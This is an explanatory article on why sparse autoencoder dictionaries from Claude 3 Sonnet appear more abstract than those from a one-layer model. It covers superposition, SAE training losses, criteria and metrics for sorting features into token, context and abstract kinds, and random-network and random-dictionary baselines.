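# From token-in-context features to abstract features: why dictionaries trained on deep language models look different from those trained on one-layer models

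## Sparse autoencoders and the two studies being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the SAE's dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use dictionaries because the entries are often easier to understand than the larger network's neurons.

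Anthropic published two studies of sparse autoencoders about eight months apart. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained dictionaries on a very small one-layer language model, and most of the features it described responded to particular words, scripts or kinds of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained dictionaries on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, and described features that respond to the same concept across languages and even in images. The difference may well arise because bigger, deeper models have more abstract features, but a good deal besides the model changed between the two studies.

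### Inside a transformer

Both models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes only part of a character (Arabic letters often take two tokens). It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, passes the vectors through one or more layers, and converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" a few words earlier. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. In the one-layer model, it multiplies a vector of 128 numbers by a matrix to get 512 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU operation), and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 128.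 The 512 units in the middle are the neurons, and their values after the ReLU are the MLP activations.

The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the vector they receive, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Halfway through a deep model, the residual stream at a given token is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far, whereas MLP activations come from a single block. A one-layer model has one round of attention before the MLP and no layer after it, so what the neurons compute has to help predict the next token more or less directly.

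### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying such a model neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A much-cited neuron in an older image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

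The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, that is, its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this with tiny networks and synthetic data. In one case the network had to store five input properties in only two dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so five directions must overlap, and the presence of one property leaks a little into the readings for the others. If the properties rarely occur together the leak costs little, the ReLU filters some of it out, and the network can afford to store more than two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep learning theory, states the two conditions plainly: only a few concepts may be active on any one input, and the network must tolerate some interference.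 *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the same picture as a ranking of quantities:

$$\text{active concepts} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{concepts} \ll \text{combinations of active concepts}$$

where $\ll$ means "is far smaller than".

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building models without superposition, but gave up because training can favor neurons that respond to several situations even when there is no superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain and right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx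 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires in both, although a model with a single neuron has no superposition. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token, a list of $n$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $m$ entries. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each entry:

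$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned vector of $n$ weights and $b_i$ a learned constant. Because of the ReLU, the activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is either zero or positive, so entry $i$ is either off or on with some strength. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

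where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, again $n$ numbers, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector, the same for every token. Each entry, with its direction and its activation on each token, is a feature. The word carries no claim that the model itself uses the entry as a unit, a question on which Bricken and colleagues were explicitly agnostic.

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

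$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A feature stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, which makes the activations sparse. The loss has no term for how understandable or abstract a feature is, or for the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, which is what they care about.

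The formula above is the one from 2024. In 2023 every direction had length 1, so the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$ dropped out. The encoder also subtracted $\mathbf{b}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ first, and the error term was an average over the $n$ numbers instead of a sum. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) set out the new version, which lets the lengths vary. The factor is then necessary because without it the SAE could halve every activation, double every direction, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty. The team also began to rescale the activations before training. As a result, the values of $\lambda$ in the two studies (0.004 in the main series of 2023 runs, 5 in 2024) are not comparable, and the larger value does not imply that the later dictionaries were sparser.

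The main dictionary of 2023 recovers 4,096 feature activations from 512 neuron values. In general, 512 values are not enough to solve for 4,096 unknowns, and the problem becomes tractable only if nearly all of the unknowns are zero. Even then, finding the exact answer is computationally very hard, and there are stronger algorithms than an SAE for approximating it. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because its encoder is only about as powerful as an MLP layer, which makes it less likely to recover structure that the model itself could not access.

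A dictionary's expansion factor is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activations, $m/n$, so the dictionary just mentioned has an expansion factor of 8. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and it depends heavily on $\lambda$. With dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on a one-layer model's MLP, Anthropic found about 100 active features per token at $\lambda = 2$, 39 at $\lambda = 5$ and 20 at $\lambda = 10$, while the normalized reconstruction error rose from 0.03 to 0.13.

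There is no agreed number of features that should be active per token. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, recalled a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models, and a commenter, Joseph Bloom, replied that the true number might be very high. Later SAE designs enforce sparsity differently. A "TopK" SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of features active for each token. Anthropic confirmed that two of these designs beat the L1 version at the trade-off between error and number of active features. Both studies compared here used the L1 version.

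### The one-layer study

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer because they regarded it as about the simplest language model that nobody really understood. A small model also probably has fewer concepts to find and takes little compute to train for a very long time. With only one layer, each feature's effect on the next-token prediction is close to linear, which makes it easy to calculate, though they conceded that this linearity made their results less likely to carry over to models with more layers. They trained two copies from different random starting points, each on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text that leans towards scientific writing. To train the SAEs, they used about 8 billion vectors of MLP activations, collected by running the model on 40 million passages. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, or expansion factors of 1 to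 256, but most of the close analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026. They studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was selling at the time, which accepts both images and text. It had already been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle layer. The SAEs' training data resembled parts of Sonnet's original training data and included no images or conversations in the assistant format.

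On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reported dictionary sizes somewhat overstate the number of features in use. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives three reasons for training its SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP, so the SAEs take less compute to train. A deep model may also spread one concept over the neurons of several layers, in which case a dictionary for a single MLP would catch only part of it, while the residual stream adds the parts together. Most important for the comparison, the researchers chose the middle layer partly because they expected it to contain abstract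 features.

### What changed between them

| | One-layer model (October 2023) | Claude 3 Sonnet (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 1 | Unpublished |
| Model size | Residual stream of 128 numbers, 512 neurons | Size and width unpublished |
| Place in the network | MLP activations | Residual stream |
| Relative depth (position as a fraction of all layers) | 1, though the only layer is also the first | About 0.5 |
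| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 features; main dictionary 4,096 | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| Expansion factor | 1 to 256; main dictionary 8 | Unknown, because the width is unpublished |
| Sparsity penalty | On the activation, with directions of length 1 | On the activation times the length of the direction |
| Training data of the model | The Pile, 100 billion tokens | Anthropic's internal data |
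| Training data of the SAE | About 8 billion activation vectors from The Pile | Activations on text similar to parts of Sonnet's original training data |
| Fine-tuning | None | Yes |
| Takes images | No | Yes |

The rows for relative depth and dictionary size are hard to compare. Relative depth hardly means anything in a one-layer model, whose only layer is both first and last. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many features as the largest one from 2023, and the largest has 8,192 times as many as the 4,096-feature dictionary that got most of the attention. But nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the Sonnet dictionaries' expansion factors, meaning the number of features divided by the width of the vectors they reconstruct. If Sonnet's residual stream were 8,192 numbers wide, for example, the three expansion factors would be 128, 512 and 4,096, and at half that width they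 would double. Even known expansion factors would not settle whether the two sets of dictionaries were equally fine-grained, because a larger model presumably has more concepts to represent. This matters because larger dictionaries tend to break broad features into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

The researchers also changed how they examined features. In 2023 they could test their best examples against simple rules about characters, such as whether a string falls in the Arabic block of Unicode. Such rules don't work for a concept that can appear in any wording, so in 2024 they relied much more on another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge whether a passage fitted a feature's description. They also looked for sophisticated features because they expected a larger model to have them, and the effect of that search could easily be mistaken for a difference between the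 models' features.

Templeton and colleagues write that the earlier features reflected a shallow knowledge of the world because they came from a one-layer model. This explanation of the contrast is plausible and may account for most of it, but their study was not designed to test it. They do not report training a dictionary on Sonnet's first layer with the same settings, or one on a small model with the same number of features. The two studies differ in the layer, the model's depth and size, the kind of activations, the training objective, the size of the dictionary, the data, the fine-tuning and the model's ability to take images. Comparing them cannot by itself show which of these differences made the features more abstract, or by how much.

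## How to tell token, context and abstract features apart

One dictionary is more abstract than another if a larger share of its features are abstract. Finding that share means sorting features by a rule that two people would apply in the same way, and this is harder than the usual labels suggest. Most of the features that researchers have described fall into four kinds:

- A token feature fires on one token, or its variants (capitalized, plural and so on), nearly wherever that token occurs.
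- A token-in-context feature fires on one token only in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose.
- A context feature fires on most tokens of one kind of text, such as Arabic script or base64 strings (binary data written out as letters and digits).
- An abstract feature fires on a meaning across different wordings, languages or media, so that no token or script predicts it.

### Two shares and a worked example

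Bricken and colleagues tested their best examples for specificity, meaning that the expected context is usually present when the feature fires, and for sensitivity, meaning that the feature usually fires when the context is present. Both tests also work for a single token. Suppose a feature fires $F$ times in a sample of text, the token it fires on most often occurs $T$ times, and the two coincide $B$ times. Then

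$$\text{share of firings on the token} = \frac{B}{F} \qquad \text{share of the token's occurrences that fire the feature} = \frac{B}{T}$$

In an invented example, "the" occurs 50,000 times in a million tokens of text, and a feature fires 500 times, 490 of them on "the". Because 98% of its firings are on "the", the feature looks like a detector for that word. But it fires on only about 1% of the word's occurrences, which makes it a token-in-context feature if the context explains which ones. Suppose 10,000 of the tokens are mathematical prose, containing 600 occurrences of "the" and 480 of the 490 firings. The feature then fires on 80% of the occurrences in mathematics and on only 10 of the 49,400 elsewhere, so it is a token-in-context feature. It isn't a context feature for mathematics, because it fires on only about 5% of the mathematical tokens. If the 490 firings had been scattered over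 the occurrences of "the" without any pattern, the rate would have been about 1% both in mathematics and elsewhere, and the feature would have belonged to none of the four kinds.

| Kind | Share of firings on one token | Share of that token's occurrences that fire it | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | High | High | Nothing |
| Token-in-context | High | Low | The firings fall in one kind of text and cover most of the token's occurrences there |
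| Context | Low | Varies | The firings fall in one kind of text and cover most of its tokens |
| Abstract | Low | Varies | The firings follow a meaning when the wording, language or medium changes |

The share of a token's occurrences on which a feature fires does little to identify context features. An Arabic-script feature may fire on nearly every occurrence of a token for an Arabic letter, because such tokens hardly occur outside Arabic script. But a base64 feature should fire on only a fraction of the occurrences of "fr", which is also an abbreviation for French.

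Researchers have no agreed cutoffs for "high" and "low". Both shares also depend on the minimum activation that counts as a firing. Weak activations tend to be less specific than strong ones, so counting only the strong ones makes the same feature look purer.

### Hard cases

The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model also fires on Farsi and Urdu, but it is still a context feature because it tracks the writing rather than the meaning. Farsi and Urdu share an alphabet with Arabic, though both are more closely related to English. If someone wrote an Arabic sentence in Latin letters, the feature should stop firing even though the meaning would stay the same.

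Base64 shows that a feature can be broad without being conceptual. Almost any short run of letters and digits can appear in a base64 string, so no single token predicts the feature. Yet Bricken and colleagues approximated the context with a crude rule (random sequences of the 64 permitted characters) that ignores what a string encodes. Decoding the string into the text or picture it represents keeps the content but removes the character pattern that makes the feature fire.

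Topic features are harder to classify. Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as a case where no simple rule about characters would work. A feature that fires on most tokens of English text about fantasy games is a context feature. If it also fires on Russian text about the same games, it meets the definition of an abstract feature too, and it makes sense to count it as abstract because it doesn't depend on the wording.

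A feature for a famous name may be a token feature or a concept, and you can't tell which from a list of passages that contain the name. If a feature that fires on "Manhattan" is a token feature, it will also fire on the Manhattan Project and the cocktail. If it stands for the place, it should fire less on those and should fire on a description of the borough that never names it. Bricken and colleagues compare one of their features to a "Trump neuron" that earlier researchers found in a model of images and text, but they describe their person features as quite narrow, responding to a name or predicting it.

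The feature for "the" in mathematics is less clear-cut than the worked example. The feature that Bricken and colleagues describe fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows, and it makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. One could equally call it a feature for an upcoming mathematical noun phrase. Every feature in a one-layer model can also be described by the tokens it makes more likely, because it acts almost directly on the next-token prediction. The four kinds classify features by what makes them fire, not by their effects.

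### What the published measures miss

Nobody can check millions of features by hand, so researchers have proposed measures that a program can compute. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) defined two of them in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, a study of 3.9 million features that needed a rule for picking out the ones devoted to a single word. Both use a feature's 20 top activating tokens. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activation values among them, the gap ratio is

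$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the fraction of the 20 places that the most frequent word fills:

$$\text{purity} = \max_{t} \frac{|\{\,i \in \{1,\dots,k\} : t_i = t\,\}|}{k}, \qquad k = 20$$

where $t_i$ is the token in place $i$, after removing capitals and any marker for a leading space. The program they used also groups forms with the same stem, such as "climb" and "climber". With top values of 10 and 6, and one word in 14 of the 20 places, a feature has a gap of 0.4 and a purity of 0.7. Cho and colleagues count it as a single-token feature if the gap is at least 0.3, the purity is at least 0.6 and the token is a complete word.

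Purity cannot separate token features from token-in-context features, because it depends only on where the feature fires and ignores occurrences of the word where it doesn't. This makes it a rough version of the first share above. The "the" feature in the worked example would probably score close to 1, and so would a feature that fired on all 50,000 occurrences of the word.

The gap ratio doesn't help with this, and the two highest values it compares can belong to the same word. One published example, a feature for "follow", has a purity of 1.00, so all 20 places hold forms of "follow". Its gap of 0.40 therefore compares one form of the word with another and doesn't measure how far "follow" stands above other words. The cutoff of 0.3 is also easy to pass by chance. When Cho and colleagues drew random activation profiles over 20 tokens, the top 1% had gaps above 0.77. They call their rule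 conservative, and it may be as a whole, but much of its strictness comes from requiring a complete word. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that requirement alone cuts the number of qualifying features from 4,227 to 364. It also excludes features for word fragments, many of which would be token features under the definition used here.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that runs the other way, from narrow to broad, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For each feature they take the passages that activate it most and add up its activation on each distinct token. They describe the calculation in words. As a formula, if $A_t$ is the total activation on token $t$, token distribution entropy is

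$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token and $\ln n$ for one that spreads its activation equally over $n$ tokens. If all 500 firings in the worked example are equally strong and the ten stray ones fall on ten different tokens, the entropy is about 0.14. A feature that fires on every "the", with the same proportion of stray firings, would have about the same entropy, so entropy doesn't separate token features from token-in-context features either.

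Entropy's larger weakness is that a high value rules out a single-token feature but doesn't distinguish between the other kinds. If a base64 feature, a feature for the idea of betrayal in any language, and a feature that fires on an arbitrary jumble of tokens each spread their activation evenly over 1,000 tokens, all three have an entropy of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness.

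Their own examples show why. They print two randomly sampled features from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. The highest entropy among the sixteen is 0.738 (the values are presumably rescaled), for a layer-24 feature that a language model could describe only as parts of words, often endings, with some descriptive role. A layer-28 feature has an entropy of 0.423, yet all five of its printed passages mention Procter & Gamble, a name that takes several tokens. It could be a feature for the company or for the spelling of its name, and its entropy is compatible with both.

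### Tests of invariance

An abstract feature, as defined above, keeps firing when the surface form of a text changes but its meaning stays the same. The direct way to test for one is to change the surface form, keep the meaning fixed, and see whether the feature still fires.

A translation test measures how many of the passages that activate a feature still activate it after being translated. The new language should use a different script, because a word like "Manhattan" is spelled the same in French and English. The test also needs unrelated passages in the new language, because a feature for numerals or full stops would fire on the translations too. For example, suppose a feature fires on 90 of 100 English passages about earthquakes, 75 of their 100 Japanese translations, and 2 of 100 unrelated Japanese passages. Neither the English word nor the Japanese script can explain that pattern.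 If the feature had fired on 70 of the unrelated passages, it would have had little to do with earthquakes.

A paraphrase test does the same within one language, by rewriting each passage without its characteristic words. An image test replaces the passage with a picture. It also helps to keep the word and change the meaning, as with the Manhattan Project. These tests can be run without a description of the feature, since one can translate or rewrite whatever passages activate it. This is an advantage because descriptions can make a feature sound more conceptual than it is.

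Passing such a test is stronger evidence than failing it. A small model trained mostly on English may be unable to process Japanese at all, in which case even a feature that responds to an idea in every English wording would fail in Japanese. The image test can't be used on a text-only model, so comparing a one-layer model with Claude 3 Sonnet on images would favor Sonnet regardless of their features. The fairest comparison between the two would probably use paraphrases.

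### What random networks produce

Some features in a dictionary would appear even if the model had learned nothing, because text has structure of its own that a network can pass along to its activations. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer model and training a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. The dictionary contained many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They based this description on looking through the features and did not count how many were of each kind. They conclude that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone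 would.

It isn't surprising that token features survive the shuffling. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of strengths that are nearly all zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, random or not, gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

which is the same sparse list with new directions. At the input of a transformer, the simplest such list records which token stands at each position. A random network scrambles the vector for "nature", but it scrambles it in much the same way every time, and a sparse autoencoder can learn the result as a feature. Heap and colleagues make this argument and add experiments on small random networks with a ReLU, which also seemed to preserve sparse structure and perhaps to increase it. They leave open whether this is what happens in a full transformer.

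Heap and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that turn tokens into numbers and back
- the model as it was before any training
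- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word has no consistent vector from one occurrence to the next

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each one. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, and it had to predict from the explanation alone whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

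The randomized models scored far closer to the trained models than to the control. At 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits what Bricken and colleagues saw with one layer. Heap and colleagues first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the current title, which is about the metrics, is a safer summary. They do not claim that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing extra.

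The features show how a random network gets a good score. One feature, from layer 20 of a fully randomized Pythia-6.9B, fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is plainly a token feature, but its explanation describes nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another randomized feature fires on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen, and its explanation mentions religion. Anyone who sorted features by their explanations would mistake token features like these for abstract ones, even though the random network has learned no concepts.

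Entropy did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the randomized ones, whose features did not become more complex with depth. Among the sixteen printed features from the trained Pythia-6.9B, a tiny sample, entropy averages 0.09 for the six from layers 0, 4 and 8, and 0.47 for the ten from layers 12 to 28. But the noise-fed control also had consistently high entropy. Five of its printed features, all from layers 0 to 8, have entropies between 0.56 and 0.61, above the average for the trained model's later layers, and explanation scores between 0.46 and 0.57, which is about chance. Entropy cannot distinguish incoherent features like these from abstract ones.

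Combining the two measures works better. When Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against explanation score, only the trained model had features that were high on both, firing on many different tokens and still matching their explanations. Being high on both rules out features that fire on a single token or a jumble of tokens, but not context features, since "fires on base64 strings" is a good explanation of a feature with high entropy.

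### What random dictionaries produce

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomized parts of the dictionary. Most of their experiments use layer 12 of Google's 26-layer open model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per dictionary. One baseline froze the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another froze the encoder's weight vectors, so that what made each feature fire was largely random, and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

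The best of these baselines scored close to fully trained dictionaries on the usual tests. With the SAE design that the paper features most, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, the best baseline scored 0.69 and full training scored 0.72. On editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Some of the best-scoring features in the frozen dictionaries had abstract-sounding descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

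These results are weaker than they first appear. No single baseline achieved all of those scores. Frozen directions scored 0.69 on identifying concepts but only 0.55 on editing, and soft-frozen directions scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on identifying concepts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across repeated runs on three model layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing.

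The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$, so the features almost certainly cannot line up with it exactly. But a direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $\mathbf{u}$ can still have the form

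$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the concept's direction, the feature has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So training can still tilt every feature a long way toward something meaningful, and this baseline's good scores are weaker evidence than those of the fully frozen ones.

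The model in these experiments was trained, so its activations presumably contained plenty of information about meaning, and even a partly random dictionary could pick some of it up. The results therefore show that a feature can have a conceptual description and a good score without being a unit that the SAE discovered, but not that the model lacks abstract representations. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

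### What a claim of greater abstraction needs

An average interpretability score cannot support the claim that one dictionary is more abstract than another. Features for single tokens are easy to explain, so a dictionary with more abstract features could well have the lower average. Among the sixteen features from the trained Pythia-6.9B, the average score is 0.92 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.81 in the later layers, where the features are broader. Higher entropy than in a randomized copy of the same model is better evidence, because it suggests that training added something beyond token identity, but this could be context features rather than abstract ones.

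Striking examples are a poor way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. The Sonnet dictionaries are far larger than the one-layer ones, so they would yield more striking examples even if the same proportion of their features were striking.

A sound comparison would draw a random sample of features from each dictionary and run the same paraphrase and translation tests on all of them. It would then repeat the tests on a randomized copy of each model. If every token's vector is random, the vectors for "dog" and its Russian equivalent are unrelated, so hardly any features should pass. Those that do give an estimate of how many pass without any learning, and only the excess over that number would count toward a difference in abstraction.

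## What the one-layer dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues give most of their detailed evidence for four context features, which fire on Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew script. They picked these features because a program can recognize the contexts from their characters, and they describe them as cherry-picked. The four features show how good a feature from a one-layer model can be, but they don't show how common such features are.

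### Testing a feature against a proxy

The researchers compared each feature's activation, token by token, with a computed score that stands in for the context, which they call a proxy. For a string $s$ the score is

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

which is above zero when the string is more likely in that context than in the data as a whole. They used a logarithm because features in this model add to the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, so a useful feature should roughly track a log-likelihood. Since a feature can also respond to earlier tokens, they scored several strings ending at the current token and kept the highest score.

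$P(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$. The other probability depends on the context. In the DNA proxy, each of the letters A, T, C and G has a probability of 1/4. In the base64 proxy, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has a probability of $10^{-10}$. The token "fr" therefore has a probability of $(1/64)^2 = 1/4096$ as base64. If "fr" made up one in 100,000 tokens overall (an invented figure), its base64 probability would be about 24 times its overall frequency, and its score would be $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$.

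Arabic and Hebrew have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so the proxy can use Bayes' rule instead:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The program sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character is in an Arabic block and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so $P(\text{Arabic}) = 0.0013$ and an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6. Adding a full stop drops the score to about −16.4, because punctuation shared with other scripts doesn't count as Arabic.

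### How well the four features did

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each feature and its proxy, and between each feature and the closest feature in a dictionary trained on the second copy of the one-layer model. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Context | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
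|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, more than 600 times its share of the training data. The figure is 25% for the weakest activations and rises to 98% for activations above 5. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, lists three possible reasons why the weak activations are less specific to Arabic. The first is that the proxy used to identify Arabic text wrongly rejects spaces and line breaks within it. The second is that the model may not recognize Arabic reliably, since it is very weak and often processes only half a character at a time. The third is that the dictionary may be too small, so concepts without their own feature weakly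 activate other features.

The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample of passages, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a second Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. When a character is split into two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the last, and a third feature fires on the first. Several features therefore represent Arabic script together, and the correlation of 0.74 understates how well the dictionary as a whole captures it.

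With DNA, most disagreements between the feature and the proxy come from errors in the proxy. The proxy excludes "TGG AGT" because of the space, and it excludes the "5'-" that scientists write before a sequence, although the feature fires on both. In all but two of the published disagreements, the feature was responding to DNA. The feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. The lower figure for Hebrew may be partly due to another feature, which fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters.

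The base64 feature has the lowest correlation with its proxy, mainly because the proxy is too broad. Hexadecimal strings use only digits and the letters A to F, which base64 also allows, so the proxy scores them highly too. But the dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature doesn't fire there. The base64 feature also tends to skip single digits inside real base64 strings, which another feature covers. Its correlation of 0.85 with its counterpart in the second model supports this explanation, because the proxy played no part in training either dictionary. Two features that agree this closely are probably tracking something real that the proxy describes badly, though they could also share gaps.

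### Token-in-context features

Bricken and colleagues' examples of token-in-context features include "the" in mathematical prose and "<" in HTML. Both come from their smallest dictionary, which has 512 features for 512 neurons, so even a small dictionary can find features of this kind. Larger dictionaries contain many more, as broad features split into narrower ones. In the second-largest dictionary of the main series, over a hundred features respond primarily to "the", each in a different context. The researchers saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and punctuation such as full stops.

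Other features depend on a particular sequence of tokens. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Another fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. It fires on 0.02% of tokens, which reflects how much scientific writing The Pile contains. A series of features in the second-largest dictionary seems to have memorized part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many open-source software licenses.

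Bricken and colleagues published no count of features by kind, so we can't tell whether token-in-context and context features dominated these dictionaries. They write of the "prevalence" of such features and call the "sheer volume" of token-in-context features striking, but they also write that the dictionaries' features vary enormously and that no short summary could capture their range. The dictionary with a hundred-odd features for "the" has more than 22,000 features in total (one is numbered 22,414), so even 200 would be less than 1% of it.

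The researchers could have made a rough count. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, but he rated how interpretable they were and didn't sort them by kind. In an appendix, they label a feature "single token" if the same token has the highest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. They used this rule to compare the trained model with the shuffled one, which had more such features, but the text doesn't include totals. Like lexical purity, the rule couldn't have separated token features from token-in-context features. "Dominated" is therefore an impression, although the researchers had looked through a great many features.

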